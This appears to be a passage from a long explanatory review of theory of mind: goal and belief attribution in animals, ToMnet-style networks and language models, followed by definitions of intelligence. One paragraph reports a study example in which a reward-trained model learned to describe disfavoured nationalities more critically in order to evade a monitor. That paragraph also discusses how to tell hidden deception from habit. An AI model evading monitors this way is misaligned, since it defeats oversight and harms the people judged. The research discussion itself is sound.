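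Tests based on this idea have had mixed results. Dogs failed one, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, ravens that had themselves looked through a peephole guarded their food more carefully when the peephole was open and they could hear another raven behind it. Great apes also passed a gaze test in which some of them had learned that they could see through a solid-looking barrier.

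These experiments are about what others can see, but the same design could test goal attribution. An infant could learn by touch that a red screen is soft cloth and a blue one is solid board, then watch an unfamiliar agent set off towards a toy behind one of them. An infant that attributes a goal should expect the agent to push through the red screen and go round the blue one. An infant with only learned links between colours and other agents' movements should have no expectation. It could still generalise from its own abilities to the agent's behaviour, but that would be a large part of attributing a goal.

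The ravens paper also discusses Andrew Whiten's proposal that an animal may connect cues to responses through a single internal state, such as "wants the food". Linking each of five cues directly to each of five responses takes 25 links, but connecting them through one state takes only ten. A new cue linked to that state should then affect all five responses at once. Heyes may be right that the animal learns by association, but it could acquire such a state that way, so she could still be wrong about what it has learned.

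### Networks that watch other agents

Researchers can control everything an artificial network has observed. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a network that predicts what agents in small grid worlds will do from their observed behaviour. One part summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another summarises what it has done in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make predictions. The researchers built in these three parts but no planner or list of possible goals, and they trained ToMnet only to predict behaviour.

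In one experiment, each world was an 11 by 11 grid with random walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own preferences among the objects and took the best route given those preferences. After watching an agent in one world, ToMnet could predict its route and its final object in another world with different walls. When an agent was shut in a chamber with only a blue object, ToMnet predicted that it would take the blue object, even if the agent preferred the pink one. Its predictions therefore depended on both the agent's preferences and the obstacles, as goal attribution requires.

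ToMnet's summaries grouped the agents by preferred object, even when it had been trained only to predict their next move. Kobayashi and colleagues' network also learned to track an expert's subgoals without being given any. When walking carried a large penalty for some agents, ToMnet's predictions also reflected effort. It predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way for an object would do so again. Its predictions were less certain when the agent had taken the nearest object, because the agent might only have been saving steps.

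#### Unfamiliar agents

In a harder test, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred each new agent's kind from its behaviour and adjusted its predictions. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

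The new agents were still of familiar kinds, but a simpler experiment tested ToMnet on unfamiliar ones. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly preferred a single action, and in another, most agents mixed them. After seeing a new agent move left once, an ideal observer using Bayes' rule would give it a 96% chance of moving left next time if the observer was used to the first population, but only 25% if it was used to the second. ToMnet learned to approximate these predictions for the population it had trained on, so it did worse on agents from another one. When it trained on both populations, it learned to predict agents from both.

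*ToMCAT* (2025) extends this design to teams, with a single network that predicts several kinds of agent from the viewpoints of different observers.

#### Separate places for beliefs and desires

ToMnet's summaries mix everything it has learned about an agent, so researchers can't easily change its estimate of what the agent wants. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a more structured model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. In their simulation, each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, such as a café or a classroom. Each has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed.

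The model has one output for the pedestrian's desires and another for the pedestrian's beliefs. It predicts a destination only from these outputs and the current path, not directly from the pedestrian's history. Its training data also included the true desires and beliefs, which nobody could supply for real people. The model therefore had to learn how to infer these mental states from behaviour, but not which kinds of mental state exist.

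On familiar pedestrians, the model identified the destination 36.3% of the time after seeing half the path and 55.6% after seeing all of it. On pedestrians with new preferences, it scored 36.1% and 56.9% at the same points. The table shows results from a harder test, in which the pedestrians also had combinations of false beliefs that never occurred in training. Random guessing would score about 4%.

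| What predicts the destination | After half the path | After the full path |
|---|---|---|
| Past destinations only | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| A network that sees only the current path | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| A network that also sees the pedestrian's history | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| The same network, also trained on true beliefs and desires | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| The structured model | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Inverse planning | 39.8% | 94.2% |

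Inverse planning did best here partly because its assumption about how pedestrians walk closely matched how the simulator moved them. That advantage could disappear with real people. The structured model's success with new pedestrians shows only that it can handle new preferences and beliefs, because these pedestrians used the same map and chose destinations in the same way as those in training. ToMnet did worse when the way agents chose changed, and Doering and colleagues didn't test their model on such a change.

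The model uses the desires it infers to predict where a pedestrian is going, but it makes little use of the beliefs it infers. Changing a pedestrian's inferred desire halfway along a path, for example from attending a class to getting food, raised the predicted probability of places that suited the new desire by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed in the inferred beliefs lowered its probability by only about 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. A version of the model without beliefs predicted destinations about as well as the full model.

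Beliefs may be harder partly because each pedestrian believed that at most five of the 24 places were closed, so there was little to learn from.

### Many beliefs and goals fit the same actions

Suppose the neighbour walks past a café. He may not want coffee, or he may want it and believe that the café is shut. An observer can infer goals and beliefs together, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does, by applying Bayes' rule to pairs of a goal $g$ and a belief $b$:

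$$P(g,b\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid g,b)\,P(g,b)$$

Say that he wants either coffee or sugar, that he thinks the café is either open or shut, and that all four combinations are equally likely at first:

| He wants | He thinks the café is | Chance that he walks past | Probability after he walks past once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Open | 0.05 | 2% |
| Coffee | Shut | 0.9 | 33% |
| Sugar | Open | 0.9 | 33% |
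| Sugar | Shut | 0.9 | 33% |

The probability that he wants coffee falls from 50% to 35%. However often the observer sees him walk past, the probability never falls below a third, because the other three combinations predict exactly the same behaviour. To tell them apart, the observer would have to change the situation, for example by putting up an "open" sign that the man can't miss. If he still walks past, he probably doesn't want coffee.

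Assumptions about rationality cause a similar problem. A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. In the noisily rational rule, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $Q_g$ leaves every probability unchanged. Observers choose between such interpretations by assuming that agents usually act in ways that help them get what they want. That assumption is sensible, but observers can't derive it from the actions alone.

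This problem arises when people try to tell whether an AI system is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

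One of their AI examples is a language model that learned from reward to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It might have been trying to hide what it was doing, or only have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they can't be sure from the summaries alone. They recommend changing what a model believes about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, researchers could tell this model that no monitor will read the summary. If it had been avoiding the monitor, it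 might now mention nationality openly, whereas a habit should produce the same critical descriptions as before.

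## What language models represent about other minds

To predict where someone will go, an observer often needs to know what they believe as well as what they want. A neighbour may stay away from a café, for example, because they think it is shut. Psychologists test whether children understand this with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move, but a child who keeps track only of the marble says the box.

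### Why a correct answer proves little

A language model was trained on many versions of this story, so it could give the right answer by repeating the usual ending. It could also use a rule of thumb that doesn't mention beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that it's enough to know that people look for things where they last saw them.

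The early results were inconsistent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski, who had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to such tasks could make its predecessor, GPT-3.5, fail them. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still said the person would expect chocolate.

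Later models had similar trouble with harder stories. Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories in which characters come and go, talk to each other and move things, then searched for the ones that were hard for models. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. The models date from 2024 and the stories were chosen to be difficult, so these scores are weak evidence of how often today's models fail. Adults sometimes fail reworded versions too.

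### A game with different kinds of ignorance

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the story with a game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. If one is a baker and the other a surgeon, for example, the words might be "flour", "scalpel", "gloves" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

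- If both know both professions, they should choose "gloves", which suits both.
- If only the baker knows both, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of baking.
- If each knows only their own, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two versions. In the second, most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, made it 20–30% of the time. That is better than the 6% expected from random choice, but the player who knew both professions often failed to allow for the other's ignorance. In the third version, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. So wording still matters for a much stronger model than the ones Ullman tested.

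The third version may be too strict, however. A baker who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon, which makes "gloves" a sensible choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage.

### How a model retrieves what a character saw

Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside the models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reported the first results, using linear probes trained on the outputs of a model's attention heads. Many heads mainly carried information about what was true in the story, and a smaller group also carried information about what a character believed. Changing these heads' activations substantially changed the model's performance on belief questions, so the model uses the information, but the experiment doesn't show how it works out what the character believes.

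Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model does roughly this:

1. It marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are the second.
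2. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle next to the mark for "first drink". It does the same for Carla, the cup and "second drink" at the word "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their marks to the last token before the answer.
4. Attention at that token finds the place with matching marks and retrieves "first drink".
5. Attention then uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" and retrieves it.

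Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In each, the model puts one copy of a mark beside some information and another where it will need that information, then fetches it by matching the two copies. This kind of binding lets a model work out what Tim loves from a list of people and foods.

An experiment on the last step supports this account. The researchers started with a story in which the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, and a question whose answer was "coffee". They then ran the model on another story in which the answer was "tea", the first drink, and copied the activations at the last token into the original run. When they copied them from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". This makes sense if those layers contain "first drink" but not yet the drink itself, because the model would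 then answer with the first drink in the original story.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. Suppose the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. The right answer is "unknown" unless the story says that Bob can observe Carla. When it does, the model creates a mark for the relation between Bob and Carla and uses it at later tokens to retrieve information about Carla. That information is probably her order mark, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

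This is a good account of how the model finds the answer, with two reservations. The prompt states that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the model didn't have to supply the link between seeing and believing. Also, nothing in these stories changes after someone has seen it, so Bob is either right about a drink or has no belief about it. The stories therefore don't test how the model handles a belief that conflicts with reality.

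### Keeping belief and reality apart

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied the conflict between a character's belief and reality. Their models read sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or what is true. They varied the order of the two clauses because a model that just repeats the last colour would otherwise look competent. One model with 3 billion weights chose the right colour 87% of the time in a similar task, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. The models with 7 billion weights did well in either order.

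The larger models used two mechanisms. One is a small part of the activations, the "value slot", that holds a colour. The researchers found the part that controlled answers about belief. When they changed its contents, answers about reality changed almost as reliably as answers about belief, so the slot doesn't separate belief from reality.

The other mechanism, the "router", operates where the model completes the sentence. Steele and colleagues copied a small part of the model's activations from a question about someone's belief into a question about the cup's real colour. The belief question involved a different object and a different colour. The model then answered with the colour that Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour from the belief question, so the copied part had changed which colour the model looked up without supplying one. When the researchers removed the belief router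 from one model, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%.

A probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the colour belonged to the belief or to reality, but the slot that controlled the answer didn't distinguish the two.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues asked whether a model handles false beliefs with mechanisms specific to understanding people or with more general ones. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the work on Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In another version, Alice watches him move it. The model has to predict where Alice would go to find the truck.

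They matched this with two tasks that don't involve anyone's point of view. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the picture shows the truck. Psychologists have long used such "false photographs" as a control for false beliefs. The other task is a few lines of Python. After `b = a.copy()`, changing the list `a` leaves `b` as it was, so `b` is like an outdated belief. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

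#### Two groups of attention heads

The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another. If $z$ is the model's score for an answer before the change and $z^*$ its score afterwards, the head's effect is

$$s=\big(z^*_{\text{predicted}}-z^*_{\text{original}}\big)-\big(z_{\text{predicted}}-z_{\text{original}}\big)$$

This is positive if the copied output moves the model towards the answer the researchers predicted.

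The experiment used pairs of prompts to test whether a head carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date or carries the answer itself. In one pair, Alice believes the truck is on Elm Avenue both times, so that is the right answer to both prompts. In the first prompt, the truck leaves Elm Avenue without her knowing, and in the second she watches it arrive there from Juniper Lane. If a head carries the information that her belief is out of date, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should push the answer towards Juniper Lane, even though this is wrong for both prompts. In another kind of pair, Alice's belief is out of date both times but the streets are swapped, which picks out heads that carry the answer.

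The heads found with the two kinds of pair were largely different. Those that responded when a belief differed from reality were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that retrieved the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When a pair changed both things at once, each head's combined effect was close to what adding its two separate effects predicted, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. The result for Gemma was almost the same.

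The divergence heads were also similar across tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for Python. The researchers then took 22 divergence heads from the belief task and measured how their average outputs differed between outdated and up-to-date cases in each task. Adding the difference from one task while the model worked on another pushed it towards the wrong answer. The table shows the size of this push relative to that of the task's own difference:

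| Task the model was doing | Difference from beliefs | From photographs | From Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal from a few lines of code can make the model treat Alice's belief as up to date or out of date. Transfer from the belief task to code is weaker, perhaps because the researchers chose the heads for their role in the belief task.

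#### From divergence to answer

Sahin and colleagues propose that the divergence signal directs the retrieval heads to the old or the new location. When they subtracted the average difference between false and true beliefs just before the retrieval heads, the heads switched from attending to the old location to attending to the new one. Adding the difference to stories with true beliefs did the reverse.

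But only 5% of the model's answers switched to the other location in the false-belief stories, and only 31% in the true-belief stories. Undoing the change to the retrieval heads' queries reversed 21% of the shift in the model's preference in the false-belief stories and 58% in the true-belief stories. Redirected attention therefore explains part of the shift, but it is unclear how the signal produces the rest.

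It's also uncertain exactly what the signal represents. In all three tasks, a representation that differs from the world contains the older value, so the signal could mean "use the earlier value" rather than "this differs from the world". A story in which Bob falsely tells Alice that he has moved the truck would distinguish these two meanings, because her belief would be false but newer than the truth.

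### Whether a general mechanism can represent a mind

In people, the brain's right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many neuroscientists interpret as evidence of specialised machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the models, though they leave open that it exists elsewhere. A sceptic might say that a mechanism that treats a person's false belief the same way as a false photograph can't be representing that person's mind.

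That seems too quick. A system can represent a mind using parts that it also uses for other things, just as the baker uses the same memory for the shop's opening hours and for what her neighbour likes. The question is whether the representation plays the role of a belief. Unlike a photograph, a belief affects what someone does in a way that depends on what they want. Sahin and colleagues' food-truck question doesn't test this, because Alice goes wherever she thinks the truck is. Suppose instead that she owes Bob money and wants to avoid his truck. If she thinks it's on Elm Avenue, she should take Juniper Lane, so the same change to her belief should now have the opposite effect on where she goes.

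A model can infer Anna's belief from a direct statement of it or from a description of what she saw. Steele and colleagues' results provide some evidence that both lead to a shared internal state. Before instruction training, the part of the models' activations that controlled beliefs from one source had 74–97% of its usual effect on beliefs from the other. This resembles the single internal state that Whiten proposed for animals, but that state would affect several kinds of behaviour, and Steele and colleagues measured only the colour that the model named.

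The models therefore represent what a character takes to be true, and they use these representations to answer questions. Nobody has yet shown that the representations do the rest of what beliefs do.

#### Understanding what a speaker means

A model with a general understanding of minds should use it in conversation too. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm means the opposite, and a listener can work this out by considering what the speaker knows and intends. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same internal mechanisms for this kind of inference as for answering questions about mental states.

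Across 48 models, accuracy on questions about mental states had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on conversational inference, and predicted it better than general language ability did. In 20 models, the researchers then looked for units that were more active for stories about mental states than for matched control stories. Setting these units to zero, up to 1% of each model's total, reduced performance on both kinds of task more than disabling the same number of units whose activity didn't differ between the two kinds of story.

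The evidence for shared machinery is reasonable, but that machinery may not be for understanding minds. Disabling these units had a similar effect on an object-tracking task, and it didn't clearly damage conversational inference more than general language tasks. The units found using stories about communicative intentions should have been the most relevant to conversation, but they lacked the predicted effect. These results would make sense if both kinds of task depend on tracking who has what and where things are.

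### Goals and intentions

There is much less evidence about how language models represent what someone wants. ToMnet and the model built by Doering and colleagues weren't language models, and they learned only from movements through simple simulated worlds.

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for representations of other agents' beliefs, desires and intentions in two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. They gave one copy of a model a transcript of a negotiation over food, water and firewood. They then put that copy's activations from a single layer into a second copy and asked the second copy what each negotiator believed, wanted or intended. With the best layer, it identified desires about 35–40% of the time, beliefs about 25–28% and intentions about 15–21%.

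Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mostly in their early layers, because accuracy was highest there. A simpler explanation is that the early layers still contain much of the original text, so the second copy of the model could infer the answers from the negotiation text. This would also explain why activations from the first layer did about as well as any others.

The paper also illustrates how a model can identify a goal without acting on it. A model correctly answers "firewood" when asked what its negotiating partner wants, but offers water when asked only to continue the negotiation. It makes a suitable offer when prompted to consider its partner's mental state.

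There is not yet a version of Steele and colleagues' experiment for goals. Researchers could replace a model's representation of "wants firewood" with one of "wants water" and check whether its predictions about what the person will request, accept and complain about all change to match. Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether their divergence heads help with goals. There is no obvious reason why they should, since a person's lack of firewood doesn't make their desire for it out of date.

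### Persuading without planning

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of mental states. Moore and colleagues argue that most tests of it measure only whether a model can predict what someone will do, whereas people also use it to change what others do. They distinguish three kinds. Associative theory of mind means linking signs of a mental state with the behaviour that usually follows. Causal theory of mind means treating beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind means using that understanding to choose what to say or do in an interaction.

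#### The game

One test for planning is a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them.

In one example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes both safety and fast development. If it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A. But if it also learns everything good about a third proposal, B, it chooses B. So the persuader has to reveal those facts about A and C while withholding some of what is good about B.

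In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, it has to ask. A persuader who reveals $n$ of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P=\left(\tfrac79\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac67\right)^n+\left(\tfrac57\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would ruin the attempt, and the bracket is the chance of then including both needed facts. The best random strategy is to reveal six facts, which wins only 7.5% of the time.

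#### People and o3

The researchers compared people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The target was first a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. In a second experiment, people played the target with values that the researchers assigned. In a third, they used their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded:

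| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. Against people with assigned values, it asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden version and still succeeded about half the time.

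The study's central finding is that o3 could persuade people without the planning that the program required. When Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen given the same facts, o3's success in those hidden games fell from 51% to 2%. Human persuaders' success also fell, from 34% to 2%, so they weren't relying on such planning either.

In the second experiment, the targets almost never chose an option that was worse for them than the program's choice, so they weren't simply being fooled. They volunteered information, and when two options seemed equally good, they could choose the one that met the persuader's goal, whereas the program kept its first choice. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people cared about.

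The results with human targets are less precise than those with the program. The researchers excluded many games because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values, so the 94% figure is based on only 18 games. The differences between o3 and people in the two hidden versions with human targets weren't statistically significant.

#### Whether o3 only associates

Moore and colleagues suggest that people used a causal understanding of the target while o3 relied on associations, but the evidence that o3 did so is weak. In the revealed version, o3 had to work out which facts would change the target's choice and which would spoil the attempt, and it did this three times as often as people. Moore and colleagues suggest a simple rule that matches facts to the target's preferences could be enough. But a rule that uses what someone knows and values to predict how a new fact will change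 their choice is close to a causal model.

Clearly, o3 failed to find out what it needed to know before revealing facts. Moore and colleagues accept that limits on planning, memory or keeping track of knowledge, or the program's unusually uncooperative style, could explain this failure. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by requiring o3 to ask about every value and every known fact before it reveals anything. If it then did as well as in the revealed version, its problem would be deciding to ask rather than understanding how beliefs and values lead to a choice.

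## What a system would need to count as intelligent

In Moore and colleagues' persuasion game, o3 often won without finding out what the other player knew. Whether this counts against its intelligence depends on the definition. Some definitions consider only what a system achieves, while others also consider how it does so. They give different verdicts on these three systems:

- a giant lookup table, which contains a prepared reply to everything anyone could say to it
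- Lind's learner, the simulated ape that takes a tube because of stored values alone
- a current language model working as an agent, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measure the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

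An environment $\mu$ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards and that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, which has an upper limit. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The measure is a weighted sum of the agent's expected total rewards across all environments, in which each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

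The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula gives the same four numbers followed by 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for expecting simple patterns. They give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

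Lind's learner should score higher than Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter describe an even simpler agent, which records the average reward that follows each action in each situation. It scores higher than Deep Blue because most environments have some regularity it can exploit, but it fails on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times the reward for a turn of resting. The simple agent considers only the next reward, so it stays at the bottom. Lind's learner could learn to climb if it could see where it was, because its second stored value would make the top of the slide attractive. It would still do badly in an environment that rewards only doing something different from last time, because it doesn't remember its last action.

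Nobody can calculate a language model's exact score, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performing well in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to share this doubt is that environments with long descriptions, such as an office or a family, get so little weight that an agent could learn to handle them all and its score would hardly change.

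### Efficiency in learning something new

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. Designers can make a system good at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, without making it able to handle a new one. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A more intelligent system gains more skill from the same starting knowledge and experience. The measure also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

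Lind's learner acquires a skill in a few trials, but it has to start again with each new tool, because the value it learned for a tube carries no information about a hook. Language models are harder to judge. They train on far more text than anyone could read, which counts against their efficiency, but after training they can learn an unfamiliar game within a single session.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games based on Chollet's ideas, tests this ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the games have no stated rules or goal, so an agent has to discover both what its actions do and what counts as winning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that let it keep notes, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test. The model scored 99.9% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to a news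 report by EconoTimes (2026).

Memory made a large difference to the performance of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the set-up kept its earlier reasoning and condensed that reasoning when it grew too long. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, so it seems fair to judge the model together with its memory. On that basis, current agents do very well by Chollet's criterion in games of this kind.

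This efficiency may not be all there is to intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this efficiency but accepts that the efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no test of behaviour could be enough to establish that a system is intelligent. Block imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine then searches the list for conversations that begin like the present one, picks one at random and types its next line.

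This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. A human equivalent is Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so the grandmasters thought of all his brilliant moves.

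One objection is that nobody could build the machine. With $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences in a conversation, the list would have $10^{1500}$ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the claim under attack is about what intelligence is. Someone could instead add that an intelligent system must produce its replies without storing so many cases. But this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it accepts Block's point.

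Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments. A table that covered only conversation would score poorly, as Deep Blue would, but a large enough table could come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, because very complex environments carry little weight and the total reward in each environment is limited. This position is reasonable for engineers who want to know how well a system works, but it means that the measure can't show whether the system has options or plans.

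Chollet's definition handles the table better. If a judge taught the table a new game during the hour, it would look like a fast learner because it already had sensible replies prepared. But it would get no credit under this definition, because all its skill was there at the start. So Chollet's criterion also requires an examiner to know more than how the system behaves during the test, including where its skill came from.

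Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human being. Martians who behaved as we do but processed information differently could still be intelligent. The argument excludes one kind of processing. Block admits to having no full account of the "richness" that the table lacks, but suggests that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. Lind's learner has a little of this richness, since it acquires its own values from experience, but it does so with a single rule for updating two numbers.

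A language model with 72 billion weights is far too small to be Block's table. It also computes intermediate results, as Gurnee and colleagues found when swapping "spider" for "ant" in a model's internal state changed its answer from 8 legs to 6. It could more plausibly resemble another machine Block describes, which combines a smaller store of conversations with a bag of tricks. Experiments that change a model's internal states can test this for particular abilities, but they have covered only a few so far.

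Block also thinks that a computer simulating every particle in someone's body would not be intelligent, even if it controlled a robot that behaved exactly like that person. This is less convincing than his point about the lookup table, because the simulation would reproduce the steps of the person's thinking, all of which the lookup table leaves out.

### Dennett's ladder

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, offered a more positive account in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Dennett ranks creatures by how they test what to do:

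- **Darwinian creatures** have fixed behaviour. Natural selection tests it by killing those whose behaviour doesn't work.
- **Skinnerian creatures** try different actions and repeat the ones that bring reward.
- **Popperian creatures** first test actions against an inner model of their surroundings and discard the worst. The name comes from Karl Popper, who observed that this lets our hypotheses die in our place.
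- **Gregorian creatures** also think with tools they get from their culture, above all words.

Lind's learner is an almost purely Skinnerian creature. The lookup table is not on the ladder, because its programmers did all the testing before it first ran. Jensen and colleagues' maze network is Popperian, because its imagined moves change which move it makes. The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is close to Sloman's distinction between reactive and deliberative systems.

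Language models don't fit neatly on the ladder, because they learned from human words before they acted on anything. They have the Gregorian creature's tools and use them when they write out a solution, find a mistake and try another method. But a model with these tools may still not test its options. When Claude represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes, for instance, nothing showed that it compared the lines they would lead to. A model can therefore be Popperian in one task and not in another.

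### A theorem about general agents

Dennett's ladder leaves open whether a creature could become very capable without an inner model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that in one sense it couldn't. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions, their effects have fixed probabilities, and it can get from any state to any other.
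2. Someone can give the agent a goal made of up to $n$ subgoals in order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
3. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

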